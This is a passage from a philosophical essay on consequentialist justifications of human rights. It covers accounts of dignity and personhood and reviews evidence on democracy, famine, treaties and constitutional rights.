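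Hare, Raz and Tasioulas therefore all accept that everyone's equal interests matter equally, but Hare adds the interests together, while Raz and Tasioulas consider each person's separately. Rodríguez-Toubes Muñiz (2010), in *La utilidad de los Derechos Humanos* ("The Usefulness of Human Rights"), defends a similar starting point, arguing that if I think my interest in living with dignity gives everyone a reason to secure it, I must think the same about your identical interest. He concludes that human rights have a moral value partly independent of the well-being they produce. But Hare could accept this argument and still deny the conclusion, so it needs further support.

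Tasioulas still has to say when an interest is important enough to justify a duty. The interest in not being enslaved seems clearly important enough, because the planters have so little claim to what they would lose. The severely disabled woman's right to nursing is a harder case, since how much she is owed must depend partly on what it costs other people. An interest theorist can compare her need with the burden on each taxpayer and ignore the number of people who would enjoy the park. If 10 million taxpayers share the £200,000 cost of her care, each pays two pence. But thousands of people might need equally expensive care, and at some point the burden on each taxpayer would become too great. Her right would then depend on how common her condition is, though trivial interests still could not outweigh her need, however many people had them.

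### Personhood and dignity

Griffin begins with our narrower interest in personhood, the capacity to choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life. This limits what can count as a human right. In an example that Rodríguez-Toubes Muñiz discusses, someone gets on a bus without paying because he knows it will do no harm. Griffin thinks the rider acts unfairly but does not infringe anyone's human rights.

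Personhood does not settle where the protection should end. If the state took a little of your blood by force, you could still live the life you had chosen. Griffin therefore adds what he calls practicalities, facts about human nature and society such as the limits of our understanding and our tendency to bend rules in our own favour. Because of these facts, a right needs a clear boundary with a margin of safety. Gibbard's argument for simple principles is similar, but he treats human fallibility as part of the reason to recognise the right at all. For Griffin, fallibility helps to fix the boundary of a right that people have because they are persons, so a person living among infallible officials would still have the right, though perhaps with a narrower margin.

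A drawback of Griffin's account is that its rights do not belong to every human being, since infants and some people with severe brain damage lack the capacity on which he bases these rights. A consequentialist can easily include them, because they can suffer and other people can harm them. Tasioulas also includes them, because he bases rights on both universal interests and human dignity, an equal moral status that everyone has by being human and that raises humans above other animals. But he then needs to explain why belonging to the species matters so much, when some humans have no greater mental capacities than some animals.

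Zylberman doubts that we can explain rights by something more basic in this way. Philosophers often understand dignity as a special value that each person has by nature. But Michelangelo's and Bernini's statues of David may each have a value that we cannot measure or compare, and we do not owe a statue respect. So a theorist who starts from value alone has not yet explained why we owe respect to a person. If he builds the duty into the value, he has assumed what he set out to explain.

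Zylberman proposes instead that dignity and rights are equally fundamental, and that we can understand each only through the other. The postwar German constitution connects them this way, since it declares human dignity inviolable and then acknowledges human rights "therefore". To explain how people can have rights that nobody recognises, Zylberman compares rights to salt's capacity to dissolve. Salt has this capacity before anyone puts it in water, but only water brings it out. Similarly, a slave has rights before anyone respects them, and others make those rights fully real by recognising them.

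On this view, the slave's right to be free does not depend on Juba's economy, or on whether her master could be trusted. Consequentialists might object that Zylberman has only described the right they are trying to justify. Zylberman would answer that some concepts are too basic for the kind of justification they want, and that we explain these concepts by showing how much of our moral thinking depends on them. But this does not yet make the right universal, because Zylberman deliberately leaves aside who has dignity and why. A planter who accepted the whole account could still deny that it applied to slaves. To answer him, we would have to point to something that slaves and planters have in common, such as the capacity to suffer or to direct their own lives.

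## Evidence on whether protecting rights does good

Unlike Zylberman, a consequentialist cannot treat rights as basic, so she needs evidence that protecting them does good. We can test two steps of the derivation we built from Mill's chapter: a rule has to protect people from some threat, such as rulers who lock up their critics, and people have to gain enough when officials generally comply with it. Research on treaties and constitutions mainly examines whether writing a rule down changes what officials do, while research on democracy and famine mainly examines what people gain when officials respect certain rights.

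### Democracy, health and growth

Tudor (2025), in *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do*, counts a country as democratic only if it holds elections, protects the freedom to speak, write and assemble, and limits what elected leaders may do. Democracy in this sense is a set of civil and political rights, so its effects are evidence about the combined effects of those rights.

*Impact of democracy on economic, human, and societal development* (Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since 2010 and concludes that democracy improves economic growth, health, gender equality and peace. It finds mixed results or no effect for poverty, economic inequality, corruption and education. Tudor is more positive about education, reporting that schooling rises by 1.3 years on average when a country moves from the least to the most democratic category, though it is less clear that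 children learn more. One explanation is that voters can see whether the government has abolished school fees, but not how well teachers teach.

The evidence on health is stronger. Tudor cites a study covering 1962 to 2002 in which democracies had 17 fewer infant deaths per thousand than authoritarian countries. Countries differ in many other ways, so comparisons within families are more convincing. Researchers in sub-Saharan Africa followed tens of thousands of mothers and compared children of the same mother. Infant mortality fell by 1.8 per cent where a multiparty election brought in a new leader, and did not change where the incumbent stayed or nobody competed. This suggests that the benefit comes from the power to remove a government rather than from voting itself, although other things may have changed along with the leader.

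Human rights are supposed to protect everyone, so it also matters which infants survive. Ho, Mabeu and Pongou's *Democracy Reduces Inequality* (2026) compares siblings in Africa between 1960 and 2016. According to PoliSciData, it found that democracy seems to have helped the more vulnerable infants most. Tudor reports that poor and marginalised citizens are generally less likely to share in democracy's benefits, and that in Africa infant deaths fell only in rural areas. Both accounts could be true if many of the vulnerable infants were rural.

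Growth is harder to study, because dictatorships tend to collapse during recessions. New democracies therefore start out poor, and in a simple comparison democracy would appear to cause a slump that began before it. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) controlled for each country's earlier GDP and fixed characteristics, and estimated that becoming a democracy raises GDP per head by about 20 per cent in the long run. Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years and reach the full 20 per cent after about 25. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

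Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that this effect explains little of the difference in income between countries. In the sample of 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, GDP per head was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere. Adding 20 per cent to the lower figure closes $415 of the gap, or about 7 per cent. But a consequentialist needs to show only that people do better with political rights than without them, and a fifth more income is a large benefit.

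In 1999 Sen thought there might be no clear relation between democracy and growth in either direction. He did not think this weakened the case for democracy, because he regarded political participation as valuable in itself. The evidence has since become more favourable. Tudor counts fifteen global studies from the past decade, of which thirteen found that democracy had a positive effect on growth and two found such an effect only under certain conditions or through indirect channels.

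Some autocracies have grown very fast, and Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding leader, argued that such governments can plan better for the long term. Tudor replies that in every decade since the 1960s, autocracies have been overrepresented among the slowest-growing economies as well as the fastest. The spread matters as well as the average. Suppose one dictatorship doubles people's incomes from $2,000 to $4,000 and another halves them to $1,000. Average income rises, but people who fall to $1,000 may lose more well-being than the others gain. If nobody can tell in advance which kind of dictatorship a country will get, a consequentialist has a reason to prefer the system with fewer disasters.

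### Famine and the free press

Sen's best-known argument for political rights is about famine, the worst of these disasters. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) claimed that no substantial famine has ever struck an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He thinks famines are easy to prevent, because the people who starve are mostly those who can no longer afford food, and a government can restore their incomes by giving them paid work. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has a strong reason to do this.

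China's government faced no pressure from free speech or elections during the famine of 1958–61, which killed nearly 30 million people, and it left the policies that caused the famine uncorrected for three years. India had its last famine under British rule in 1943, four years before independence. Sen's argument supports several steps of the derivation. Everyone has an interest in food, rulers who cannot lose office may neglect that interest, and free speech and elections give people a way to make rulers act.

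India's record since independence is less clear than Sen suggests. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen 2003) examines the 1966–67 drought in the state of Bihar, which Sen does not count as a famine. According to one survey, average consumption in several regions fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. Registered deaths in 1967 were 34 per cent higher than in 1968. In the worst-hit areas, farm labourers ate 1,210 calories a day and people with land to cultivate ate 1,840. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that the Bihar drought meets Sen's own description of a famine, a sudden collapse in food consumption that hits some groups much harder than others.

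He agrees with most of Sen's theory and denies only that a free press is enough to prevent famine. Newspapers turned the crisis into a political drama, and those in Bihar accepted the official but mistaken explanation that crop failure had caused it. The government also restricted trade in food between states, so rice cost more than three times as much in Bihar as in Punjab. These mistakes could continue without censorship.

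Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, note that the official figures imply between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths in Bihar, though some scholars think the figures are too poor to support any estimate. The central government was at first unwilling to help because it regarded the state government as incompetent and out of favour. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election, and after it lost, the new government declared one. The election therefore gave politicians a reason to hide the problem, but it also voted them out of office.

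Plümper and Neumayer explain such delays by the cost of relief. A government that ignores a famine loses the victims' support, but one that pays for relief through higher taxes or food prices loses support among everyone else. When the victims are few, doing nothing may win more votes, so elections protect large groups better than small ones.

To test this, Plümper and Neumayer studied 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000, in which 35 famines caused deaths. Slightly under a third of the countries were democracies, and they had nine of these famines, nearly their proportional share. Famines in democracies killed about 43,000 people on average, compared with about 82,000 in autocracies, though these averages depend heavily on a few enormous famines. When they controlled for income, civil war and other factors, democracy still reduced deaths, and food aid from abroad saved more lives in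 democracies, especially when famine affected much of the population.

More recent work suggests a larger difference between regimes. Raffael Hueberli's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) classifies 22 famines by the kind of government in power.

| Kind of government | Famines |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy, with no meaningful elections | 13 |
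| Electoral autocracy, with unfree elections | 8 |
| Electoral democracy, with competitive elections but weaker institutions | 1 |
| Liberal democracy, with the rule of law as well | 0 |

The absence of famines in liberal democracies is weaker evidence than it looks, because few African countries have been liberal democracies for long. The data cover about 2,500 country-years. If liberal democracies accounted for 100 of those, we would expect them to have had about one famine even if the kind of government made no difference. The results also depend on which governments are classified as democracies. Hueberli's single democratic case is Nigeria in 2016, so he cannot have counted the Sudanese famine of 1988 as one under a democracy. Plümper and Neumayer did count it, and at an estimated 250,000 deaths it is the largest of their nine cases. If we call a democracy "functioning" only when it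 prevents famine, Sen's claim becomes true by definition.

In both cases, the victims had little political power. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press in the late 1980s, but Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in the assembly and that the press largely disregarded them. In Nigeria, the victims lived in the politically marginal north-east, where Boko Haram insurgents blocked aid and the army controlled journalists' access. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal compares famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression and finds that very few strike countries that score above their region's average. Almost all the exceptions are in states too weak to act or affect a targeted minority.

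Famine also has causes that a free press does not directly address. The World Peace Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* attributes 36 famines since 1870 mainly to war, 16 to climate and other natural causes, 11 to government policy and 5 to genocide. A country can also avoid famine without democracy. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) says Kenya had done so since independence.

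Sudden cuts in food aid are a more direct test of whether accountable governments respond. Gamso (2024) found that democratic leaders make up for such cuts and authoritarian ones do not. Food Manufacturing's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls* reports that undernourishment rose by 2 percentage points in Eswatini, an absolute monarchy, after a cut in 2010, and fell by about 3 points in democratic Mongolia after a cut in 2007. Two countries prove little, but the wider pattern fits Sen's explanation well.

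### Do treaties restrain governments?

People may gain a great deal when officials respect a right, but a law that confers the right may do nothing to make officials respect it. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, tested whether treaties improve countries' practices, using data on 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better practices than those that had not, but many broke the treaties they had joined. In a later summary, Hathaway added that the difference was not very large. For the Convention against Torture, it was almost impossible to detect.

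Other researchers found that countries' human rights records sometimes worsened after ratification. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* explains this as a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify treaties for show and sometimes go on to commit more abuses, but the treaties make human rights more widely accepted, and campaigners use this to improve governments' behaviour. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons similarly argued that treaties work when citizens use them in courts and campaigns. People in stable democracies have less need to do so, and people in stable dictatorships have little chance of success, so she expected treaties to help most in countries between the two.

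The finding that treaties do little may also result from how researchers measure abuse. They rely on reports by monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that these monitors have become stricter. According to Moore, in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, Fariss thinks the monitors look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse.

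| | Actual cases of abuse | Share that monitors report | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1980** | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| **2010** | 600 | 60% | 360 |

If abuse fell by 40 per cent while reported abuse rose by 20 per cent, and more countries ratified treaties over the same period, ratification would appear to increase abuse. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2017) adjusts the data for changes in the standard for reporting abuse and finds that countries which ratify UN human rights treaties respect rights more.

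David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov doubt that the standard has changed or that rights have improved, and Fariss has published a rebuttal. Even if Fariss is right, his result is a correlation. A government that already intends to stop torturing people has less to lose by ratifying a treaty against torture, so better behaviour could lead to ratification rather than result from it.

These studies give only modest support to the claim that treaties protect people. How much this matters to a consequentialist depends on her account of rights. On Mill's definition, an ineffective treaty shows only that society must find a better way to protect people. It is a bigger problem for Sumner's account, which depends on whether conferring the legal or conventional right is justified. If conferring the right changed nothing, it would have no good consequences to justify it.

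### Do constitutional rights work?

Constitutions have courts and police behind them, so we might expect them to do better than treaties. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested this in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). Chilton's short account of the book, which has the same title, describes a dataset of the rights in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. Chilton and Versteeg also did case studies in countries including Russia, Poland and Tunisia, and a survey experiment in Turkey.

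Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, report that constitutional rights to form trade unions and political parties, and to practise a religion, are associated with better outcomes. They find no such association for constitutional rights to free speech, free movement, education and health care, or for constitutional bans on torture. Their explanation is that organisations can defend the first group of rights. For example, a government that bans a union has to fight an organisation with members, money and a strong motive to resist, while one that tortures a suspect usually faces a single person. They had tested part of this explanation in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), which compared six political rights.

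This is awkward for a consequentialist because the benefits of the right against torture are the easiest to explain, yet a constitutional ban on torture seems to do little to secure it. The comparison between a ban and a system of warrants assumed that a ban reduces torture to zero, which now looks far too optimistic. If some officials will torture people under either rule, a consequentialist needs to know how many people they would torture under each, which she can't learn by counting constitutions.

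The finding does not show that bans are useless, because countries with a history of torture may be especially likely to ban it. A ban could then do good even if torture remains more common there than elsewhere. A written right may also help only in combination with courts, lawyers and newspapers. But Chilton and Versteeg do show that the third step of the derivation, the rule that protects an interest, needs an account of who will defend the rule. Mill's phrase about what "society ought to defend" leaves this open.

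### Should governments pursue welfare instead?

American law professor Eric Posner concludes from this kind of evidence that the world should care less about human rights. Opinio Juris' *Does International Human Rights Law Better Humankind?* (2007) quotes an article in which he wrote that the treaty system's future looked bleak although people's lives had never been better. Mortality was down, literacy and incomes were up, and economic growth had transformed China and India.

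Posner, in *Human Welfare, Not Human Rights*, therefore proposes that international efforts should aim at welfare directly. He argues that a state's duty to promote its people's welfare has wider support among governments and philosophers than the rights in the treaties. He also thinks the treaties are too vague, yet too rigid to allow some reasonable policies. Elsewhere, he gives the example of migrant workers, who can earn five or ten times what they would at home. Host countries that must give these workers generous rights may refuse to admit them.

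*Human Rights and Welfare* (2007), a reply on a trade-law blog, objects that Posner has no data to support his claim that human rights have done little or nothing to improve people's lives. It adds that rights may contribute to growth, because people cannot keep their property from officials who can torture or falsely imprison them. *The Welfarist Approach to Human Rights Treaties* (2010) criticises Posner's proposal for treaties that concentrate on welfare and ignore rights.

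Posner's examples also count against him. India grew as a democracy, and China's famine happened under a government that was trying to transform the economy, when nobody was in a position to correct its mistakes. The argument from error applies to states too, since a government has a strong motive to believe its own forecasts. Sen adds that people need free discussion to work out what their needs are, so a government that suppresses it may not know what welfare requires.

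The migrant worker example is harder to answer. Suppose a country would admit 100,000 workers if it owed them only basic protections, but 20,000 if it also owed them pensions and housing. Each worker gains 10 units of well-being by coming, and the extra benefits are worth 5 more. The first policy produces 1,000,000 units of well-being and the second produces 300,000. A consequentialist should choose the first, and so would many of the workers. But this reasoning does not extend to every protection. Forbidding employers to beat workers or confiscate their passports costs the host country very little, so it is unlikely to keep many workers out.

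Posner's objection therefore supports shortening the list of rights more than abandoning rights. It also applies mostly to treaties. Even if ratifying them achieves little, a country's own courts, elections and newspapers may do a great deal of good.

### Trust between individuals

The argument for rights between individuals depends on different facts. Experiments give some support to Pettit's claim that people cannot count on someone who calculates. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier findings that people place more trust in someone who refuses to harm one person to save many than in someone who would do it.

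Everett et al. (2018) ran four studies, with 2,086 participants in total, that separated the consequentialist belief that it can be right to harm someone for the greater good from the belief that we should care about everyone equally. In *Impartial Beneficence*, Everett argues that earlier research, which relied on dilemmas about sacrificing one person, had left out the second belief. For that belief, the studies found that participants preferred a non-consequentialist as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader.

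This fits the institutional consequentialist's division of labour between officials and private people. But it concerns whom people help, not whether they may violate rights. The results on harm are more relevant to Pettit's argument, since they suggest that a surgeon known to calculate would lose his patients' trust. They do not show how much people would lose by living among others who calculate. Participants may simply think sacrificing someone is wrong, and distrust anyone who disagrees. In that case, their distrust results from their belief in rights and cannot be the whole justification for that belief.

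Hare and Railton rely on the further claim that people who calculate make mistakes in their own favour. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested a version of this in the 1990s. They gave pairs of students the same documents about a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Students who knew their side before reading the documents made more self-serving predictions of what a judge would award, and more often failed to settle, than students who learned their side afterwards. This suggests that bias affects how people take in evidence, so asking them to think again may not help much.

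Institutions can be biased too. Tudor notes that Cuba reports a lower infant death rate than the United States, but also an unusually high ratio of deaths late in pregnancy to deaths soon after birth. Cuban doctors are under political pressure to report few infant deaths, and one way to do so is to record a death soon after birth as a death late in pregnancy.

These findings make the argument from error more plausible, because they support the claim that people who weigh up rights will raise false alarms. But the argument depends on how often they do so, which psychologists have not measured. The 5 per cent in the calculation about the surgeon was invented. A student who wants to win a lawsuit is also in a different position from a surgeon who wants to save five strangers.

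### What an average can hide

Even the best of this evidence concerns averages over many countries, whereas a human right has to protect each person. Suppose democracy reduces infant deaths from 60 to 43 per thousand, the difference of 17 that Tudor cites. Deaths could have fallen from 60 to 40 among the majority, nine tenths of the population, while rising from 60 to 70 among a persecuted minority. The improved average would not show whether the minority's rights were secure.

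Averages also hide differences between places. Tudor reports that democracies with powerful landowners, such as Guatemala and Paraguay, provide less education than the average autocracy, because landowners want cheap labour. Autocracies grew faster than democracies in the Middle East between 1983 and 2012, but democracies grew faster in South Asia between 1990 and 2018. Ethnic civil wars are substantially more likely to break out around the first two elections after a country becomes democratic. This finding is a reason to share power before holding elections, and perhaps to delay them, but not to let the government torture its opponents in the meantime.

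An online analysis, *Democracy and human rights are only associated with higher welfare holding income constant in some countries*, found that the benefits vary even between countries with similar incomes. Holding income constant leaves out any benefit that rights bring by making people richer, so the comparison may understate their value. Still, the finding is another reason not to assume that what works in one country works in all of them.

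It is also hard to tell which rights do good. Democracies protect speech, elections, courts and assembly together, and the benefits may come from only one of these. A study of the whole package cannot show what would happen if a country, for example, denied free speech to one unpopular sect but kept everything else. Chilton and Versteeg's work is especially useful because they examine rights separately. They find that some are associated with benefits and others are not.

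A consequentialist can reply that laws have to be general, so if we cannot tell in advance which countries would do better without a free press, we should go by the average for all of them. This is a good reply to a dictator who promises to be the next Lee Kuan Yew. It works much less well for the southern Sudanese, because everyone could tell in advance that the assembly and the newspapers would neglect them. To show that their rights do good, the consequentialist has to look at what happened to them, and count it even if they are too few to change the average.
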